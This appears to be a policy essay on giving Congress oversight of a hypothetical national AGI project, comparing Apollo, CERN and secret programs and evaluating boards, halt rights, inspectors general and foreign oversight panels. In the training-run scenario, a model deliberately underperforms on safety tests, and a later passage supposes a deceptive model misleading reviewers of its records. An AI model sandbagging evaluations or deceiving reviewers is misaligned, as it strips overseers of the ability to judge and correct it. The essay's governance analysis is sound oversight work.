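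Many physicists still regard the collider's cancellation as a disaster, because the United States spent $2 billion on a tunnel it abandoned and left CERN to find the Higgs boson. They may be right about the science, since a legislature that can stop a project can also stop a good one. Still, the vote shows that Congress can halt an open megaproject after construction has begun. Chevaline's cost also more than doubled, but only a few British ministers knew, and they continued the project. Secrecy was not the only difference between the two cases, since those ministers believed Britain's nuclear deterrent depended on Chevaline, while Americans did not think theirs depended on the collider.

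| Project | Authorization | Cost | Time | What stayed secret | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | A public request in 1961, then yearly votes | $25.8 billion, against a first estimate of about $20 billion | Eight years to the first landing | Some technology borrowed from spy satellites | Six landings |
| CERN's Large Hadron Collider | A public treaty, then a council vote in 1994 | About 480 million francs over a budget of 2.6 billion, by a 2001 estimate | 14 years to start-up | Almost nothing | The Higgs boson |
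| Human Genome Project | A public plan, then yearly votes | $2.7 billion, against about $3 billion planned | 13 years, two fewer than planned | The names of the DNA donors | A public reference sequence |
| Super Collider | Presidential approval in 1987, then yearly votes | Estimates rose from $4.4 billion to roughly $11 billion | Stopped after almost seven years | Almost nothing | An unfinished tunnel |

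### What voters thought of Apollo, and of AI

Most Americans throughout the 1960s thought Apollo was not worth its cost, according to the surveys reviewed in *Public opinion polls and perceptions of US human spaceflight* (Launius, 2003). Between 45% and 60% said the government was spending too much on space. People who want an Apollo program for AI often remember the original as popular, but a majority (53%) thought it was worth the cost only in a poll at the time of the first landing in July 1969.

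Poll answers about the Moon program depended on whether the question gave a price. In May 1961 Gallup told people that sending a man to the Moon would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 each, and almost six in ten opposed spending it. That price was twice NASA's first estimate, so the poll probably overstated the opposition. Opinion was closer in a 1967 Harris poll that gave no price. HuffPost reports that 46% opposed the goal of landing a man on the Moon and 43% supported it.

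Apollo had public authorization without ever having enthusiastic public support. This was not undemocratic, because voters elected a new House four times between Kennedy's speech and the landing and could have punished members for funding the program if they had cared enough. Launius concludes that leaders chose Apollo for Cold War reasons while the public went along. The atomic bombings, by contrast, were popular afterwards but were never put to a vote.

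The public seems warier of AI than it was of space. In a spring 2025 Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. That autumn, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 adults, and 64% said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe or should never be built. The institute campaigns against building superintelligence, so its result should be treated with some caution, although Gallup's result points the same way.

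Neither question mentioned a government project, a price or secrecy, so they are poor evidence of whether Americans would support Larkspur, which would cost $60 billion, or about $175 per person. A pollster could learn more by describing the open version to half of a sample and the deep version to the other half. Even a large majority for the deep version would not authorize it, because respondents would know only that they had approved something in principle.

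### The case for an Apollo model

Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, make the fullest argument for running an AGI program in the open. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They estimate that Apollo and the Manhattan Project each cost about 0.4% of national income a year, or $100 billion today, so cost does not favor either model.

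Their first argument is about public trust. People adopt a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are greater. They write that nuclear power caused 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, yet the public turned against it because of its association with bombs and invisible radiation. They think a secret military AGI program would turn people against AI in the same way. They also doubt that AGI will be a "wonder weapon". If it is a general-purpose technology like electricity, the country that uses it most widely will win, and keeping it in a secret program would slow its adoption.

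They would therefore spend the money on much more than one giant model. Their program would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural extension offices helped farmers. It would pay for research that companies neglect, safety testing, shared data and new power stations. Models that cost billions to train would still need protection from thieves, so the program would not publish everything.

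The weak point is the claim about AGI's nature. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence will decide wars, and that a country could lose everything while it was still opening extension offices. If he is right, that defeats the case for spreading the technology quickly but not the case for a public vote. Chessen and Martell also hope that presenting AGI as a peaceful scientific effort would calm relations with China. Apollo is an awkward model for that, since Kennedy presented it to Congress as part of a contest with the Soviet Union.

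### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, the US government's largest openly announced AI program, gives scientists shared computers, data and AI models for work on problems such as fusion and new materials. It is not an AGI project, but President Trump's order of November 24, 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The administration also presented it as the biggest mobilization of federal science since Apollo, according to *Trump orders ‘Genesis Mission’ for AI companies to work on scientific breakthroughs* (Beaumont, 2025).

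Trump started the Genesis Mission by executive order, without a vote in Congress. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that an order cannot create money or legal powers. The mission could begin because a law of July 2025 had already given the Energy Department $150 million for AI models, including "self-improving" ones. Congress had thus approved the first money four months before the president announced the mission. The House science committee held a public hearing in December, where its chairman said he was eager to learn more (Babin, 2025, *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin*). A bill to give the order the force of law went to the same committee that month (U.S. Congress, 2025).

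Much of what followed is public. Nuclear News' *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the department invited proposals for $293 million in funding. In July it selected 278 projects. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits 4, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest will spend $60 million over three years on making nuclear plants quicker to build and cheaper to run. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) states that further awards in October brought the total to 297.

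Part of the Genesis Mission is military. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) lists faster design and testing of nuclear weapon components among the mission's goals. In June, the nuclear weapons agency, NNSA (2026), announced Aires Tide, a test vehicle that its engineers had developed with AI. Officials made these aims public without revealing a weapon design.

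The order is weaker on reporting. It requires the energy secretary to follow classification rules and vet the platform's users, but leaves open who those users will be. A yearly report on progress goes to the president through the science adviser and the budget director. The order does not require a copy for Congress, so a committee that wants one has to ask for it or require it in a spending law.

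Congress's strongest influence has been over money. Wilkinson reported that both chambers rejected a $1.2 billion request for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft from November would cap Genesis work in three of the department's offices at about $468 million, and the Genesis mission was still running on the previous year's funding. But other agencies have pledged more than $5 billion, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support. The companies' share does not pass through Congress, so a committee that examined only the Genesis budget line would miss much of the program.

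People can also argue about the mission in ways that a classified program would not allow. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that Representative Deborah Ross supported the mission but attacked the administration's cuts to the science it depends on. Gil has had to answer reports that his office was diverting research money to Genesis, which he disputes (Zhang 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, urges Congress to demand concrete goals before it supports the mission. That is good advice, because the mission's stated aim, to "double the productivity" of American science, is hard to check.

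### International projects

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers plans with opposite rules on openness. In February 2025 the European Commission used it for a proposed network of very large computing centers, backed by €20 billion, that European scientists and companies could share. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium that would be highly secure and the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. Its existence would be public, as CERN's is, but it could hardly follow CERN's rule that results be published.

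Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* favors a different precedent, Intelsat, which countries set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members voted in proportion to their investment, so the United States began with about 61% of the votes. The founders called the arrangement interim, and a permanent agreement in 1973 reduced American control.

Forethought's version would have nine founding members. Five are the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and the other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making advanced chips. The founders would hire one or more companies to build AGI and would ban other large training runs in their territory unless the project approved them. Half the computers would be in the United States. Every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could shut down the data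 centers, and each founder would hold only part of the encrypted model weights.

Each country's votes would depend on its share of the project's equity. The United States would hold 52% and the other eight founders 15% together. Other countries and private investors could hold the rest, but companies and individuals would get no votes. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company, setting limits on the AI's values or releasing a model, would need two-thirds, so the United States could block them. If countries held all the equity, the United States would need nearly 15 more percentage points to pass a major decision, almost exactly the other founders' combined share. The plan also calls for two-thirds of the founders to agree.

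Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains that the votes matter so much because, if AGI led quickly to superintelligence, the project that built it might become a world government in practice. Several democracies sharing control could then stop any one of them from turning authoritarian, and an expiry date would let them renegotiate once they understood what they had built. The draft treaty would end the interim arrangement no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

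The plan is better at dividing power among governments than at returning it to voters. A Dutch citizen, for example, would elect a parliament that supervises a minister with a small share of the project's votes. In the United States, presidents can make many international agreements without the two-thirds Senate vote required for a formal treaty, so Congress might have to insist on its own vote. Forethought describes the plan as unfinished, and its author has grown more hesitant about it, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe.

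### Objections to building in the open

A legislature can authorize an AGI project in public without publishing its methods, which addresses critics' objection that openness spreads dangerous knowledge. The Human Genome Project could publish everything because a human DNA sequence is not a weapon. Publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which had killed tens of millions of people, was a harder choice. When researchers did so in 2005, supporters expected better vaccines, while the technologists Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy called the genome a recipe for destruction. An efficient method for training AGI may be more like the virus's genome than the human one.

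Large public projects also attract political bargaining. NASA put its center for crewed spaceflight in Houston, whose congressman, Albert Thomas, chaired the subcommittee that funded the agency. A legislature could also choose sites for an AGI project's computers for political reasons, and each extra site would need its own guards. Bargaining continues in secret projects, but among different people. Feuds between design bureaus hampered the Soviet Union's secret Moon program for years, and voters and newspapers could not shame the bureaus into settling them.

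The Apollo program also gives some reason to fear that publicity starts a race. Kennedy announced his goal of a Moon landing in May 1961, and this probably influenced Soviet leaders' decision to approve their own landing program in August 1964, just as the public genome plan gave Celera something to beat. The Soviets kept their program secret until 1989 and never landed anyone on the Moon, although a late start and too little money explain more of that failure than secrecy does. An AGI announcement would surprise Chinese leaders less than Kennedy's speech surprised Soviet leaders, but a government commitment of $60 billion would still reveal something new about American intentions, and Congress should expect China to respond.

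### From science projects to weapons

The open projects are an imperfect guide to AGI because most of what they produced was safe to share. Moon rocks and the discovery of the Higgs boson, for example, could not help anyone seize power. These projects therefore make openness look less risky than it would be for AGI. However, the historical record makes secret projects look more successful than they were, because their failures are easier to hide than the Super Collider's.

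Weapons that Congress debated openly are a better test of whether public control can work when a project has real secrets. The MX was a nuclear missile with ten warheads. President Carter planned to deploy 200 and President Reagan wanted 100, but in 1985 Congress limited the number to 50 after years of public argument over cost, where to base the missiles, and the risk of provoking a Soviet attack. Members of Congress could debate these questions without the warhead designs, which stayed classified.

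Members of Congress knew what they were voting on when they funded missiles. A missile of known design does what the budget request described, so one public vote at the start would be enough. But an AGI project's managers could discover halfway through that their system has abilities nobody mentioned to Congress, so Congress would need to hold further votes as the system changed.

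## Designs for overseeing a secret AGI project

Extra votes would help only if someone in Congress knew that the system had changed. Several proposals and foreign institutions could serve as models for keeping Congress informed about a project like Larkspur, if its existence is public but its methods, weights and test results are classified. No government has tried any of these designs on an AGI project, so the evidence for them comes from nuclear safety, intelligence oversight and the rules AI companies set for themselves.

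### Hastings-Woodhouse's safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse starts with the project's engineers, because they would notice trouble first. Technical teams would report on their models at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list written in advance. They would have to report these capabilities well before they became dangerous enough to stop work. Teams would also report each time "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in method, grew by a set factor. AI companies' own rules offer a guide to the factor. In 2025, OpenAI tested its models at every doubling, Anthropic at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase.

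Urgent warnings would go through a message system modeled on CRITIC, which US agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to imminent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

An engineer who disagreed with managers about a danger could use a dissent channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants. A panel of three people, preferably from outside the engineer's chain of command, would have to resolve the dispute. The engineer could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal the panel's decision.

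Any member of staff could also halt a training run immediately by asking one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so could not be swayed by its arguments. Whoever called the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams within an hour. Longer pauses would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a saboteur could abuse this power, but thinks that a system in which staff could only request a pause might be too slow.

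The board would also control four planned checkpoints: before training, after the first stage of training, before staff use the model for research, and before the model gets access to more systems. At each one, the technical team would present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe enough. Work could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the AGI board mainly on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five expert members. The president nominates them, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department can reject that board's advice, but an act of Congress would make the AGI board's decisions binding. The AGI board would oversee technical safety and leave strategy to others.

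An internal audit team would look for weaknesses in the project's safety methods, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. The estimating team would not decide whether the project continues, so it would have less reason to bias its estimates.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for systems much more capable than today's. Following the rules would therefore mean pausing, perhaps for a long time.

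### Which features answer to Congress

Most of these features would make the project accountable only to the executive. Congress would not receive the regular reports, emergency messages or risk estimates. Its main influence would be over the board, since the Senate would confirm the board's members if the project copied the nuclear safety board.

Congress's other links to the project would come mostly from existing law. The Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates the department from within, reports to Congress twice a year, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) can audit public spending, as it did for the Covid-19 vaccine program in 2021. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that either has enough technical expertise and suggests a special inspector general, like the one for Afghanistan's reconstruction. If Congress adopted only one of these features, a special inspector general would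 be a good choice, because the office would combine technical knowledge with a legal duty to report to legislators.

The board is more vulnerable now than when Hastings-Woodhouse proposed it in September 2025. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* explains that Congress can't protect members of independent agencies from dismissal if the agencies exercise executive power. A board that could forbid a training run would almost certainly exercise such power. The Court treated the Federal Reserve differently, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, but an AGI board would struggle to show that it resembled a central bank.

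Congress could respond by forbidding spending on any large training run unless a full board of Senate-confirmed members had approved it. Firing a dissenting member would then stop the run until the Senate confirmed a successor, though a friendly Senate might do so quickly.

### What Patell and Guest would change

Patell and Guest also want Congress to know more, but their goal is to convince rival countries that the United States would not use powerful AI to destroy them. They would bar waived status for special access programs derived from AI, so the full defense committees would see the reports. The Pentagon could do this by changing its own policy, but an amendment to section 119 would be harder to reverse.

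Proposed changes to covert action oversight would replace the requirement to notify Congress "in a timely fashion" with a fixed deadline and end the president's power to keep withholding details after 180 days. The armed services and foreign affairs committees would also receive notice of operations that might amount to a use of force.

One proposal is for Congress to require consultation before the president uses force against another state. This would need careful wording. One earlier bill covered combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or that the president expected to last, more than a week. That definition could miss an AI-enabled attack, which might involve no soldiers and be over in a day.

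These changes would help Congress control how leaders used a finished system, which Hastings-Woodhouse's board would not decide. They would reveal much less about whether training the system was safe. Patell and Guest also warn that new rules for AI weapons could lead rivals to think such weapons were coming.

### A founding law and a committee to enforce it

The Larkspur Act, the open law for a classified project described earlier, could contain several of these protections. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that courts are more likely to uphold restrictions on AI if the authority comes from Congress rather than a broad reading of the Defense Production Act. The law could also make the project's director a separate post that needs Senate confirmation.

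In Germany, a small panel of budget committee members approves the intelligence services' detailed spending plans, while the full committee sees only the totals, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Kontrollgremien* (2025). The Larkspur Act would already make the project's total budget public, so Congress would only need to add a similar panel to examine the details.

Putting an expiry date in the law makes a project easier to stop, because supporters then need a majority in each house to renew it. Without an expiry date, opponents need two-thirds of both houses to override the veto of a president who wants to continue. Congress could apply the same principle to individual training runs by banning those above a stated size until it passed a short law allowing them. A single hostile senator could then delay the project for weeks, so the founding law should guarantee a vote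 by a fixed date.

Democratic senator Slotkin (2026) called in December 2026 for a joint committee on AI with the power to write laws, modeled on the 1940s committee for nuclear energy. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposed a similar body because of the danger from AI that automates AI research. Slotkin wants the committee to oversee the industry, but it could also oversee Larkspur if it had technical staff with clearance for every compartment. Because the nuclear committee became an advocate for the program it supervised, Congress might reserve some seats for members who had voted against the project.

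The founding law could give GAO an explicit right to enter the site and read its records, so that auditors would not have to fight for access as they did at the CIA. It could also protect employees who go to Congress. Current law protects contractors' staff who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about AI's risks. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

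Under current rules, most historically valuable classified records become public after 25 years, unless officials exempt them. That would be too late to influence an AGI project. Congress could instead set a separate release date for each kind of information. For example, the number of emergency halts might become public every quarter and the safety findings after a year, while training methods stayed secret for as long as they gave an advantage.

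### Oversight bodies in Germany, Norway and elsewhere

Germany's parliamentary control panel can demand files, question intelligence staff and enter the services' offices at any time. According to the Parlamentarisches Kontrollgremium's *Bericht über die Kontrolltätigkeit* (2025), the panel had 33 staff, including a unit for the services' technical capabilities, and met every week that parliament sat. The government may refuse information on certain grounds, such as protecting access to intelligence, but must explain why. It heavily redacted some of the files it supplied, and removed most of the redactions only after the panel asked again.

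The panel still has to know what to ask for. In a paper published by the Deutscher Bundestag (2020), the opposition Free Democrats complained that the panel depended on tips from the services or the media, so it mostly investigated abuses after they had happened.

Norway's committee depends less on tips because its members can search the services' computer systems directly, without the services learning what they searched for. The parliament elects the seven members, who cannot be sitting legislators or have worked for the services. The EOS Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) records 18 inspections that year and a special report on the intelligence service's unlawful storage of communications.

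But ordinary members spend only about a fifth of their working time on the committee, and it can't give the services orders. It reviews individual operations mainly after they end, although it may comment on current ones. In a crisis or war, a ministry can also suspend the committee's work until parliament decides otherwise. A government that described the AI race as a crisis could use a similar power to suspend outside inspection when it mattered most.

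Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examined which legislative bodies in six democracies could review an autonomous cyber weapon before or during its use. They found that only the US intelligence committees might be able to, and only for operations under intelligence law. Elsewhere, the laws that give overseers access to secrets often prevent them from reviewing current operations. Australia's oversight committee may not review particular operations at all, and Britain's generally can't review one until it is over. Under a rule like Britain's, if a five-year AGI project counted as a single continuing operation, overseers might not be able to review it until the AI was finished.

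Malik and colleagues prefer Canada's rule, under which a minister may postpone a review that would harm a current operation, but must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends. They would also require officials to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorizing an autonomous weapon. The committee could then question the people who had reviewed the weapon, since a false story is harder to keep up under questioning than in a written summary. The deadline would run from the authorization because officials could avoid a deadline tied to the formal review by never completing it. Nobody has tested this arrangement, but Congress could apply the same deadline to training runs and dangerous test results.

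### Four months between training runs

Suppose Larkspur's models double in capability every four months. Training starts on day 0. On day 30 an engineer discovers that the model is deliberately doing badly on safety tests. The run ends on day 90, and the next one, for a model twice as capable, should begin on day 120. The table assumes that officials follow the rules.

| Who is watching | When they learn of the problem | What they could do before day 120 |
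|---|---|---|
| Hastings-Woodhouse's board | Day 30, within hours | Stop both runs, if the president does not replace its members |
| Joint committee with a 72-hour rule | By day 33 | Question the engineers and warn Congress |
| Intelligence committees, through a whistleblower | About day 51 | Demand documents and warn Congress |
| Special inspector general | Quickly, if someone reports it; Congress may wait for the twice-yearly report | Investigate and warn Congress |
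| German-style panel | At its next meeting if the government tells it | Demand files and question staff |
| Norwegian-style committee | At its next inspection, if its searches find the evidence | Criticize the project and report to parliament |
| GAO | During its next audit, which may take months | Probably nothing |
| Defense committees, under Patell and Guest's waiver rule | Perhaps not until a yearly report | Probably nothing |
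| Voters, through declassification or the expiry date | After a year or more | Nothing |

The whistleblower's date is based on the assumption that Larkspur is an intelligence program. In that case, a 1998 law gives the inspector general 14 days to assess an urgent complaint and the agency's head another seven to send it to the intelligence committees.

Only the board could, on its own, stop the next run. The joint committee would have 87 days to warn Congress, but Congress would find it difficult to pass a new law in that time. In December 2026, Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) described AI bills still waiting for action as members discussed plans for the next Congress. If the founding law required a vote before each large run, Congress could stop the next one by refusing permission, and the joint committee's early warning would be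 much more valuable.

Automated research could make even these arrangements too slow. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a thirtyfold increase in the speed of AI research, which might require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. If training sped up as much, a four-month training run would take four days, and a 72-hour notice would leave Congress with one day. A shortage of chips would probably prevent such a large speedup. Still, Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed limit on how much AI may speed up the project would protect the time that both Congress and the engineers have to act.

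### Objections to telling more people

Executives usually object that every additional person might leak. A joint committee as large as the old one on atomic energy, with 18 members and about 20 staff, would add roughly 1% to Larkspur's 4,000 cleared workers. Politicians may be riskier than engineers, since they talk to reporters as part of their job and would know more about the project as a whole. But they don't need the model weights or detailed training methods, and they could read sensitive reports at the site and leave their notes there.

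A second objection is that legislators don't understand AI well enough to judge a safety case. Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, agrees that Congress is unprepared and recommends a commission of public and private members and independent reviewers inside AI companies. Permanent technical staff would also help. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that GAO and Congress's other support agencies could use AI to search complex records, but warns that no tool can make legislators want to oversee an agency. For Larkspur, the tool should come from a different developer, because a deceptive model might also mislead the people reading its records.

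Boards can also come to share the views of the people they supervise, especially in a small field where inspectors may later want jobs with the contractors they inspect. Hastings-Woodhouse would recruit from independent safety organizations such as METR, although an AGI project might already have hired many of the best candidates. Voting rules offer some protection. If approval takes four votes out of five and no party may hold more than three seats, at least one member from outside the president's party has to agree. A president could still nominate people from outside the party who were likely to say yes, so senators would need to ask nominees when they would vote to stop.
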